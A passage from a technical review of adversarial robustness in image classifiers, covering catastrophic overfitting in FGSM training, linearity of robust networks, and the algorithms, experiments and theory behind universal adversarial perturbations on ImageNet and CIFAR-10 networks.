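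The training loss is also a poor warning of collapse. Pan moved the weights along a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its original level, but accuracy against PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value. On this account, the weights drift towards a collapsed network because nothing in the loss counters the drift. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy against PGD drops more than eight points below its best. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard collapsed, compared with two out of four without it. As Pan notes, four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also depends on a training loss that already keeps the running average robust, and it does not fix plain FGSM training.

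Other recent work looks for the cause in the training examples or the features the network uses. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even before the collapse, a few FGSM examples lower the loss instead of raising it, and proposes a penalty to limit their number. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it previously shared between classes. The loss of features could be a consequence of the collapse rather than its cause.

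*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* instead adapts the norm that shapes the FGSM step to the gradient. This prevented collapse in every configuration tested at eight brightness steps. In an independent benchmark, the method needed only 2% more compute than FGSM training and reached 49.62% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but the version tested also used a noisy start and a consistency term.

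These failures show that less linear networks are not always more robust. A collapsed network is so nonlinear within the perturbation budget that its gradient no longer points towards the worst perturbations, and it has almost no robustness.

### Robust networks are flatter and more linear

Networks that resist multi-step attacks tend to be more linear near images than ordinary networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained with PGD or DiffAI had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same change in input. They leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or results from robustness. It is plausible that robustness leads to fewer pieces, because a perturbation that hardly changes the hidden units' inputs will switch few of them on or off.

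Two training methods give better evidence of cause, since they promote local linearity directly. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around images. They then replaced adversarial training with a penalty on curvature, measured by how much the input gradient changes over a short step, and obtained comparable robustness. This worked on ordinary image classifiers, and the penalty kept the gradient informative.

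In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin and colleagues penalised γ, the largest error of the linear approximation within the perturbation budget. Training searches for the perturbation at which the loss differs most from its linear prediction. It also penalises the predicted change in the loss there, which makes the network less steep as well as more linear. Because a more linear loss is easier to search, training needed fewer gradient steps and ran five times faster than ordinary adversarial training. The networks were less prone to gradient masking and matched or exceeded the best robustness reported on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the time.

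The penalty on steepness matters because linearity alone does not limit the damage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that FGSM training itself amounts to such a penalty when the approximation is good. To first order, the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues reduces to the clean loss plus a penalty on the gradient norm:

½·J(x) + ½·J(x + ε·sign(g)) ≈ J(x) + (ε/2)·‖g‖₁

In their CIFAR-10 experiments with small attacks of about one brightness step, penalising the gradient norm directly gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as FGSM or PGD training. With larger perturbations, the gradient can be small at the image but large nearby, so training also needs to control curvature.

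A robust network must change its slope somewhere between images to separate the classes, even if it is close to linear within the much smaller perturbation budget around each image. The idea that robust networks are more linear therefore need not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who thought that resisting perturbations would require more nonlinearity, because the two claims concern different distances. The measurements do contradict the idea that linearity within the budget is harmful in itself.

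Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the loss's gradient norms fell on training images during training but rose on test images, and that the gap grew with √d. Even with PGD training, the gradients remained much larger on test images than on training images.

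## One perturbation for most images, 2016–2017

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed in 2014 that adversarial perturbations also carry over from one image to another, but they did not measure this in a deep network. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues attacked six deep ImageNet networks and found, for each one, a single perturbation that changed the network's label on most photographs.

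### Two conditions

Write k(x) for the label that a classifier gives an image x. A universal perturbation is a fixed vector v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first constraint limits the size of v, in whichever norm the attacker chooses. The second requires that v change the label of an image, drawn at random from the kind the classifier handles, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the largest share of images that may keep their labels. With δ = 0.2, v has to change at least 80% of labels.

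"Universal" is therefore a matter of degree. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that such a perturbation should strictly be called (δ, ξ)-universal, since a larger size limit or a lower required fooling rate can make an ordinary perturbation count as universal. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) adds that the fooling rate has no natural cutoff.

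The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, regardless of the true label. Suppose a network labels 70 of 100 images correctly, and v changes 60 of the labels. Of those 60, 45 were correct and become wrong, while 15 were already wrong and 3 of them become correct. The fooling rate is 60%, but accuracy falls by 42 points, from 70% to 28%. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) prefer to report accuracy because correcting a mistake also raises the fooling rate.

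### Building the perturbation image by image

The algorithm takes a set of m images, a budget ξ and a target fooling rate. It starts with v = 0 and visits the images in turn. At each image xᵢ it does the following:

1. It checks whether v already changes the label of xᵢ. If so, it moves on to the next image.
2. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra push r, in the 2-norm, for which xᵢ + v + r gets a different label from xᵢ.
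3. It adds r to v.
4. It projects v back to the budget if v is now too large.

After each full pass, the algorithm measures the fooling rate on the m images and starts another pass if the rate is below the target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool for the second step, so every push comes from linear approximations of the network near one perturbed image. The final perturbation combines thousands of these pushes. Each pass computes at most m pushes, and fewer as v improves, because the algorithm skips images that v already fools.

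Suppose images A and B have two pixels each. A changes label once its first pixel rises by 3, and B once its second pixel rises by 4. The algorithm visits A first and sets the perturbation v to (3, 0). This does not fool B, so the algorithm adds (0, 4). The result, (3, 4), fools both images, and its 2-norm of 5 just meets the budget of 5.

With a budget of 4, the projection shrinks (3, 4) to (2.4, 3.2), which fools neither image. On the next pass the algorithm corrects v for A, then for B, and each projection undoes part of the correction. This repeats forever, and no pass ends with either image fooled. No perturbation within this budget fools both, but (3, 0) fools A, and the algorithm had already reached it halfway through the first pass.

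The algorithm may never stop, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. It does not necessarily find the perturbation with the highest fooling rate, nor does it look for the smallest universal perturbation. In their 2020 survey of these methods, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues describe the result as one of many possible solutions and not necessarily the best. The target rate also applies only to the m images in the set, so experiments are needed to find out whether v fools new images.

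### Results on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per class, and tested it on all 50,000 validation images. They limited some perturbations to a max-norm of 10 brightness steps and others to a 2-norm of 2,000. Each limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image, and the perturbations are almost invisible. The table gives the fooling rates.

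| Network | 2-norm, images used | 2-norm, new images | Max norm, images used | Max norm, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

The perturbations work almost as well on new images as on the images used to compute them, with a difference of at most 2.4 points. The table is less useful for ranking the networks, since VGG-16 has the highest rate under the 2-norm and nearly the lowest under the max norm. The two budgets are not equivalent, because changing every entry of a 224-by-224 colour image by 10 gives a 2-norm of about 3,900. The algorithm also stops once it reaches its target, so each figure is only a lower bound on the rate a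 single perturbation can achieve on that network.

A single perturbation used for all images has to be larger than one computed for a single image. In the 2-norm, it is about 15 times as long as DeepFool's average perturbation for a single image on CaffeNet, and 21 times as long on GoogLeNet. Shafahi and colleagues make a similar comparison in the max norm, where 2 brightness steps are often enough to do considerable damage if the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each ImageNet image.

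A high average fooling rate can also hide large differences between classes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that a different method fooled VGG-16 on 46% of ImageNet images, with fooling rates below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes and above 80% for 37.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also varied the number of images used to compute the perturbation. With only 500, the perturbation for GoogLeNet still fooled more than 30% of the validation images, though it was much less effective than the one computed from 10,000. At least half of the classes had no image in the set of 500, so the perturbation must exploit something that images of different classes share. Shafahi and colleagues found that attacks on Inception v3 improved significantly once the number of images exceeded the number of classes.

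Shafahi and colleagues reran the original code with 5,000 images and ten passes. The resulting perturbations lowered accuracy on new images from 70.9% to 36.0% for VGG-16 and from 69.7% to 40.7% for GoogLeNet. They were probably weaker than the 2016 perturbations. At the original fooling rate of 78.3%, at most 21.7% of the images keep their label, so VGG-16 could reach 36.0% accuracy only if the perturbation corrected about half of its mistakes.

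A simpler algorithm did more damage with the same images and the same number of passes. Shafahi and colleagues dropped DeepFool and raised the average loss directly, repeating

v ← Π( v + α·sign(average of ∇J(x + v, y) over a batch of images) )

where Π is projection and α the step size. This is PGD with one perturbation shared by all the images. The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a perturbation could in principle maximise the average by making the network extremely wrong about a single image. To prevent this, they capped the loss for each image. The method left VGG-16 with an accuracy of 22.5% and GoogLeNet with 19.8%, and it ran 6 times as fast as the original on VGG-16 and 20 times as fast on GoogLeNet. The 2016 algorithm therefore understates how vulnerable these networks are, at least when it has only a few passes.

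### Many solutions for one network

The perturbation that the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it visits the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the set five times and obtained five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. The patterns look alike, but the angle between any two of them was at least 84 degrees (a cosine of at most 0.1). They took this as evidence that universal perturbations are diverse.

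The perturbations may still share a useful direction. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with some common direction and they are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between any two is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, within the reported limit. Two random vectors in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.003. The measurement therefore shows that the perturbations are far from identical, but not whether they work for different reasons.

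### Transfer between networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried each max-norm perturbation on the other five networks. Each row of the table gives the fooling rates of one perturbation.

| Computed for | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG-F | 71.8% | 93.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
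| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Even the weakest transfer, from GoogLeNet to VGG-16, changes 39.2% of the labels. Transfer is strongest between similar designs, VGG-16 with VGG-19 and VGG-F with CaffeNet, where it exceeds 70%. It also depends on direction, since the VGG-19 perturbation fools VGG-F on 64.0% of images, but the VGG-F perturbation fools VGG-19 on only 42.1%. On average, the perturbations for VGG-16 and VGG-19 fool the other networks on 62% and 61% of images, and the one for GoogLeNet on 43%. Chaubey and colleagues note that the two VGG perturbations have coarser patterns than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Coarse patterns may depend less on the details of one network.

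Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call these perturbations "doubly universal" because they generalize across both images and networks. But all six networks had learned the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet, so the table doesn't show whether the perturbations fool networks trained for other tasks. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) tested this with networks of the same designs trained on Places-205, a collection of scenes in 205 categories. The fooling rates of the 2016 perturbations changed considerably more between the two datasets than those of perturbations computed without images. The paper attributes this to the 2016 perturbations' dependence on the ImageNet data.

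Transfer does not depend on DeepFool either. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), an evolutionary search on GoogLeNet alone produced a perturbation that worked better on ResNet-50, which has almost four times as many parameters, than on GoogLeNet itself.

### Dominant labels

The algorithm accepts any change of label, but the new labels are not spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node per class and an arrow from class i to class j if most images of class i received the label j after perturbation. The graph consisted of separate groups, and in each group most arrows pointed to a single class, which they called a dominant label. They hypothesized that dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space and are therefore easy to reach from most images.

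An experiment from 2014 gives this some indirect support. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to a CIFAR-10 network, 49.7% of its confident answers were "frog", while five of the ten classes, including aeroplanes and ships, never appeared. On MNIST, 45.3% were the digit 5 and none were 8. So some classes cover much more of the space of random inputs than others, although random inputs are very different from photographs.

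A linear classifier would also have dominant labels, for a simpler reason. If class j has weight vector wⱼ, adding v to any image raises that class's logit by the same amount, wⱼ·v. Suppose v adds 9 to the logit of one class, 8 to that of a second and 2 to all the others. An image labeled as one of the other classes changes label if the first class's logit was less than 7 below that of the current label, or the second's less than 6 below. The new label is always one of these two classes.

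The linear explanation also predicts how the classifier labels v alone. With v as the input, the logits are the same products wⱼ·v plus fixed constants, so the label should usually be the class whose logit v raises most. *FG-UAP* (2022) found this in deep networks, using its own universal perturbations. For every network tested, the most frequent label on perturbed images was the label the network gave to the perturbation itself.

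Deep networks thus behave like a linear model in this respect, but the result does not require linearity. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) argues that a universal perturbation contains its own features, which the network detects in early layers and which outweigh those of the photograph. This could also happen in a strongly nonlinear network.

The pattern may also depend on how similar the classes are. Another paper called *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) includes a similar graph for VOC2012, a smaller collection of photographs. Many images again ended up with one of a few labels, but the strongest links were between related classes such as cats and dogs.

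### Fine-tuning on universal perturbations

Training VGG-F on universal perturbations reduced its vulnerability to new ones but did not remove it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the network and trained it for five more epochs. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten, scaled to the smallest size that fooled the network on that image. They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before the extra training, and the network's error on unaltered images rose slightly.

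They repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, and the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds never brought it below 76.2%, probably because the network learned to resist the ten perturbations in the pool, while the attacker could find others nearly at right angles to them.

Later work shows that the weakness was in the procedure. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) kept all the perturbations from earlier rounds in the training data so that a network could not forget an old perturbation while learning a new one. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16 brightness steps, this gave better accuracy against newly computed universal perturbations than adversarial training with a separate perturbation for each image, which gave no protection at that size.

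Shafahi and colleagues instead updated a single perturbation after every training step, using the gradient averaged over the current batch. This took only twice as much computation as ordinary training, and it worked on ImageNet. AlexNet's accuracy under universal attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. For ResNet-101, accuracy under attack rose from 7.23% to 74.43%.

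A network that resists universal perturbations can still be vulnerable to perturbations computed for individual images. Shafahi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist universal perturbations. It classified 91.8% of images correctly under a universal attack limited to eight brightness steps, but only 17.21% when PGD computed a separate perturbation for each image. Training mostly removed the directions that work on many images at once, without making the network flat around each image.

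### Controls, and the claim of 2014

A perturbation with a 2-norm of 2,000 might change many labels whatever its direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared their universal perturbation for CaffeNet with several other vectors, scaled to the same lengths:

- a random vector
- the DeepFool or FGSM perturbation for one randomly chosen image
- the sum of the perturbations for all the images in the set
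- the average of the images themselves

At a 2-norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of the validation images, while random vectors fooled it on only 10%. The other vectors tested also fooled it much less often than the universal perturbation did at comparable norms.

The poor result for the sum shows how much the algorithm gains by accounting for the effect v already has. The algorithm skips images that v already causes the classifier to get wrong, and it computes each new push from the perturbed image. A plain sum computes every push from an unaltered image, so it includes images that v would cause to be misclassified anyway, and images far from a decision boundary contribute the longest vectors.

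Perturbations made for one image are directly relevant to the 2014 claim. At a 2-norm of 2,000, such a perturbation is about 15 times as long as the average DeepFool perturbation for CaffeNet, but it changes far fewer labels than a universal perturbation of the same length.

A linear classifier would probably be fooled more often than CaffeNet by a perturbation computed for one image and applied to others. DeepFool moves an image from its class c towards the nearest class l along the direction w_l − w_c. On an image from a third class, the same perturbation still raises the logit of l. If the weight vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, it closes the gap to l half as fast as on the original image, so at 15 times the length needed to fool the classifier on that image, it would close a gap more than seven times as large. Some images would still keep their original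 label, since a class that is close to one photograph can be very far from another. But the weak result on CaffeNet suggests that the useful direction changes substantially between photographs, as one would expect if the network is close to linear only near each image.

The 2014 claim therefore needs qualifying. Directions that work on most images do exist, but a perturbation computed for one image is usually a poor way to find them, so the attacker has to combine information from many images. The notes on Goodfellow's lecture make a stronger claim, that the offset from one adversarial example works on any other clean image, which is wrong for CaffeNet. The control tested only that network, and single-image perturbations might transfer to other images better on a simpler task such as MNIST.

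Gradients at different images must also be related. A random vector has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to reach the same flat boundary, where d is the number of pixel values, because most of its contributions cancel. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. If the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would need to be about that long. Theirs was a tenth of that length, so they concluded that the decision boundaries near different images have correlated orientations.

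## Why one perturbation works on many images: flat and curved boundaries, 2017–2018

If the decision boundaries near different images have related orientations, one perturbation can push many of those images across them. In a linear classifier, this follows directly from the formula for the logits. For deep networks, researchers proposed two explanations in 2017 and 2018, one based on slopes that the network shares between images and the other on how its boundaries curve.

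### The linear case

In a linear classifier, a perturbation v shifts the logit of class j by wⱼ·v on every image. Let A be the class with the largest shift. If the attacker multiplies v by t, A's logit gains t(w_A·v − wⱼ·v) on class j's. Once t is large enough, A has the highest logit on every image, so the classifier labels them all A.

A linear classifier therefore always has a universal perturbation, although it may be too large to hide. However large it is, it can't change the label of an image already labelled A, because A's lead over the other classes never shrinks. With L equally common labels, the fooling rate therefore can't exceed 1 − 1/L, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for 1,000. Each of the two opposite perturbations that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten 3s and 7s could have changed only about half of the labels on its own.

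Suppose classes A, B and C have the weight vectors w_A = (1, 0), w_B = (0, 1) and w_C = (−1, −1), with no added constants. The table gives their logits for three images, followed by the label.

| Perturbation | First image | Second image | Third image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 0, −2: A | −0.5, 2.5, −2: B | −2.5, 0.5, 2: C |
| (2, 0) | 4, 0, −4: A | 1.5, 2.5, −4: B | −0.5, 0.5, 0: B |
| (5, 0) | 7, 0, −7: A | 4.5, 2.5, −7: A | 2.5, 0.5, −3: A |
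| (−5, 0) | −3, 0, 3: C | −5.5, 2.5, 3: C | −7.5, 0.5, 7: C |

The small perturbation changes only the third image's label, to B, although B's logit does not rise. The larger one makes the classifier label all three images A, changing two of the three labels, which is the maximum. With 1,000 classes and a limit on the perturbation's size, one would expect a result in between, with several dominant labels.

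Each of the three images changes label under at least one of the perturbations (5, 0) and (−5, 0), since the first image keeps its label under only one of them and the third only under the other. The line through the two perturbations is a universal direction, meaning that most images change label when the attacker moves them one way or the other along it. The share of images that change label along a universal direction has no upper limit below 100%, so theorems about universal directions are easier to prove.

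### Boundary normals

A deep network has no fixed weight vectors to compare between images, but it does have boundaries. The shortest perturbation r(x) that takes an image x to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so r(x) gives the boundary's orientation at that point. Mathematicians call a vector perpendicular to a surface its normal. In the 2016 paper *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his coauthors computed r(x) for many ImageNet validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each one to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix:

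N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

For a linear classifier with two classes, every normal to the decision boundary is parallel to the same weight vector. With L classes, each normal is parallel to a difference between two weight vectors, and these differences span at most L − 1 dimensions. If the boundaries near different images were unrelated, the normals would spread over all of the roughly 150,000 input dimensions.

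The singular values of N measure how strongly the normals concentrate along a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction they share most. These values fall off quickly for CaffeNet but slowly for a matrix of random unit vectors, so most of CaffeNet's normals must lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels.

To test whether this subspace matters, the researchers drew a random vector with a 2-norm of 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular directions. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of a separate set of images, compared with 10% for an ordinary random vector of the same norm.

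Flat boundaries are enough to explain a gain of about this size. A random vector in m dimensions typically has a component of 1/√m of its length along any given direction. For a vector of length 2,000, that is 200 in 100 dimensions and about 5 in the full space. CaffeNet's boundary is on average about 130 away from an image, judging by the average size of its DeepFool perturbations. A component with a typical size of 200 and a random sign exceeds 130 toward the boundary about a quarter of the time. A component with a typical size of 5 almost never reaches the boundary, except for images that are already very close to it.

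The 2016 algorithm reached a much higher fooling rate at this length, 85%. The researchers say this is because it chooses a specific direction to maximise that rate. They also suggest that the small subspace is why a few hundred images are enough to find a perturbation that works on thousands of others.

### The flat-boundary theorem

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the argument about normals into a theorem. For simplicity they assume that every image is at a distance of 1 from its boundary, so all lengths below are multiples of that distance. They make two further assumptions:

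- There is a subspace of m dimensions that contains at least a fraction c of the length of nearly every normal.
- Up to a distance ρ from each image, the region with the image's label does not extend past the flat boundary on both sides, so a large enough move along the normal changes the label in at least one direction.

Then there is a vector v of length at most

ρ = √(e·m) / (δ·c)

where e is about 2.718, such that at least a share 1 − δ of the images change label when the attacker either adds or subtracts v. The proof draws v at random from the subspace. For any one image, a vector of length ρ has a component of at least 1 along the normal, in one direction or the other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A random v therefore works on at least that share of images on average, and some v must do at least as well as the average.

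Only the component of v along the normal matters. For a fixed length of v, this component shrinks as 1/√m as the subspace's dimension m grows, so v has to grow as √m. With m = 100, c = 1 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 82, compared with about 388 for random noise on a 224-by-224 colour image. The universal perturbation for CaffeNet was shorter still, at about 15 times the average distance to the boundary.

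Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the flat model insufficient for deep networks because of the size of m, the number of dimensions the normals occupy. A linear classifier with L classes has m = L − 1. They report that m typically exceeds L in deep networks, which makes the bound too large to explain the perturbations that attackers find.

This is a good reason to look for a better theorem, but it does not rule out flat boundaries. The bound applies to a random vector from the subspace, and a carefully chosen one can be much shorter. The theorem also does not specify the vector's sign. If half of the images need v and the other half need −v, the theorem still holds, but neither vector alone fools the classifier on more than half of the images.

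### Curved boundaries

Moving an image parallel to a flat boundary never changes its label, but a sideways move can change it if the boundary curves towards the image. For example, in a two-dimensional slice with the image at the origin, suppose the boundary has height 1 − κs², where s is the sideways distance from the image. The image then reaches the boundary if it moves 1/√κ to the left or right. With κ = 0.04, that distance is 5.

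Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a boundary positively curved when it bends towards the image in this way. Their second theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for nearly every image, at least a share 1 − β of directions have a curvature of κ or more. They measure the curvature in the slice that contains both the direction and the boundary's normal. Then a single vector v of length at most

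ρ = (1/κ)·√(2·ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ

changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, as before, the bound is about 31 for κ = 0.01 and about 10 for κ = 0.04. (These values of κ are illustrations and not measurements.)

The dimension m has opposite effects in the two theorems, because a larger subspace leaves v with a smaller component along the normal. With flat boundaries, only that component moves an image toward the boundary, so a larger m hurts. With curved boundaries, sideways movement takes the image across, and the component along the normal may point away from the boundary, so a larger m helps. The curved theorem also gives a universal perturbation rather than just a universal direction, and it makes no assumption about the normals. Neither theorem is a special case of the other.

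To find such a subspace, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how a function's gradient changes from point to point. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the nearest boundary point of a small convolutional network, LeNet.
2. At that point they computed the Hessian of the difference between the two competing logits, keeping only the part parallel to the boundary.
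3. They averaged the 100 matrices.
4. They took the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions of greatest average curvature.

On 1,000 validation images not used to find these directions, the boundary was on average strongly positively curved along them, as long as the subspace was small.

The researchers then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which ordinary noise fools the network on most images. On CIFAR-10, such noise has to be about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as long as the distance to the boundary, so the scaled vectors were still about 11 times as long as that distance. They changed the labels of nearly 85% of the validation images, close to the ceiling of 90% for a linear classifier with ten equally common labels. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors of the same length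 from the subspace of normals changed fewer labels.

The comparison between the two subspaces is the best evidence for the curved model, because the researchers chose the directions by their curvature alone and the fooling rate tracked it. They also drew slices of the boundaries of CaffeNet and LeNet along perturbations from the 2016 algorithm. The boundaries bend strongly towards the images in these slices and are nearly flat along random directions. This is weaker evidence that curvature is the cause, because if a perturbation is nearly parallel to the local boundary and still changes the label at short range, the boundary must look curved in that slice.

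The subspace also accounts for several observations from 2016. Random vectors from it are nearly at right angles to each other, which fits both the diversity of universal perturbations and the poor results of fine-tuning on ten of them. The subspaces of different networks also overlap, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between networks. LeNet and a Network in Network model share some directions almost exactly, and the boundaries of VGG-16 are mostly positively curved along a direction computed for CaffeNet.

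### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, needed no boundaries at all. They reasoned that a perturbation that strongly disturbs an early layer of a network will probably change the label too. For a small v, the change in a hidden layer f is approximately linear:

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)·v

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every hidden unit with respect to every pixel. For a batch of images, the attacker looks for the v that maximises the summed response

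Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)·v‖_q^q

within a max-norm budget. The expression adds up the q-th powers of the changes in all hidden units over all images, so a larger q gives more weight to the units that change most. Khrulkov and Oseledets call the solution a singular vector, by analogy with the ordinary kind, which maximises the 2-norm of the response under a 2-norm budget.

They solve the problem with a generalised power method. Starting from some v, they repeat

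v ← sign( Σⱼ J(xⱼ)ᵀ·ψ(J(xⱼ)·v) )

where ψ replaces each entry z with sign(z)·|z|^(q−1). Each round computes how strongly every hidden unit responds to v, then moves the pixels in the direction that amplifies those responses. At the end the attacker multiplies v by the budget.

An example with two pixels, two images, one hidden unit and q = 2 shows how this works. Let the Jacobians be (3, 1) and (−2, −1), and start from v = (1, −1). The unit's responses are 2 and −1, and the weighted sum of the Jacobians is 2·(3, 1) − 1·(−2, −1) = (8, 3). Taking the sign of each entry gives the new v, (1, 1). The responses are now 4 and −3, so the sum of their squares has risen from 5 to 25. Another round leaves v unchanged. The perturbation raises the unit's output on the first image and lowers it on the second, and both changes count because the responses are squared.

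The researchers estimated that storing the full matrix J for 64 images would take about 30 terabytes. The power method only requires multiplying J and its transpose by vectors, which deep-learning software can do without forming the matrix.

FGSM is a special case of this method, with one image and the loss in place of the hidden layer. The Jacobian is then the input gradient g. The vector v with max-norm at most ε that maximises |g·v| is ±ε·sign(g), and FGSM uses the sign that raises the loss.

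Khrulkov and Oseledets computed perturbations from 64 images with q = 10 and a limit of 10 brightness steps, then tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With the best choice of layer, the fooling rate was 52% for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet-50. Using 16 images instead of 64 still gave 56% on VGG-19, and setting q to 5 raised the rate to about 63%.

The 2016 algorithm did much worse with so few images. With 128 images, it took about 10 minutes to reach a fooling rate of roughly 20%, while the power method reached approximately 60% in about one minute with 32 images on the same hardware. The 2016 algorithm does better than the power method when it has enough images, reaching 77.8% on VGG-19 with 10,000 images and the same budget. The linearised response gives a good direction quickly, but it contains no information about labels, however many images are used.

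Perturbations also transferred well, sometimes fooling another network more often than the one they were computed for. The table gives the fooling rate of each network's best perturbation on all three networks.

| Computed for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

The VGG-19 perturbation works better than the other two networks' own perturbations. It has a pattern of sharp edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of different designs all learn to detect edges in their early layers, so spurious edges cause errors in all of them. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku, 2019) gives a more mathematical reason for regular patterns. The singular vectors of a linear convolutional layer are Fourier basis functions, which are regular waves across the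 image, and real convolutional networks were found to be sensitive to waves of certain frequencies.

Khrulkov and Oseledets hoped that the largest singular value, which measures how strongly a layer responds, could serve as a measure of robustness. Their figures give this limited support. ResNet-50 has much smaller singular values than the VGG networks, and its fooling rates are lower. But in all four layers listed for both VGG networks, VGG-16 has the larger singular value, while VGG-19 has the higher best fooling rate. Within VGG-16, the layer with the smallest of the four values produced the best perturbation. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later developed a sparse version of the singular-vector approach.

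### Principal components of the gradients

A closely related method replaces the hidden layer with the loss. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, applied it to channel decoders, which recover a transmitted message from a noisy radio signal. Lei and his coauthors credit the method to a 2022 paper by Choi and Farnia. The attacker computes the gradient qᵢ of the loss for each of N received signals and forms the matrix

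Σ = (1/N)·Σᵢ qᵢqᵢᵀ

The perturbation follows the eigenvector of this matrix with the largest eigenvalue, which is the first principal component of the gradients.

The derivation uses a limit on curvature. Suppose each gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Then moving signal i a distance α along a unit vector u raises its loss by at least

α·(u·qᵢ) − (β/2)·α²

This lower bound is highest at α = (u·qᵢ)/β, where it equals (u·qᵢ)²/(2β). Averaged over the signals, this maximum is proportional to uᵀΣu, which is largest when u is the top eigenvector of Σ. To make β finite for decoders with abrupt steps, Lei and colleagues average the loss over small random noise added to the signal.

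The derivation lets the sign and size of α vary between signals, so it finds a universal direction, whereas the experiments add the same vector to every signal. If half of the gradients were q and the other half −q, the method would give the direction of q, but a fixed step in that direction would leave the average loss unchanged to first order.

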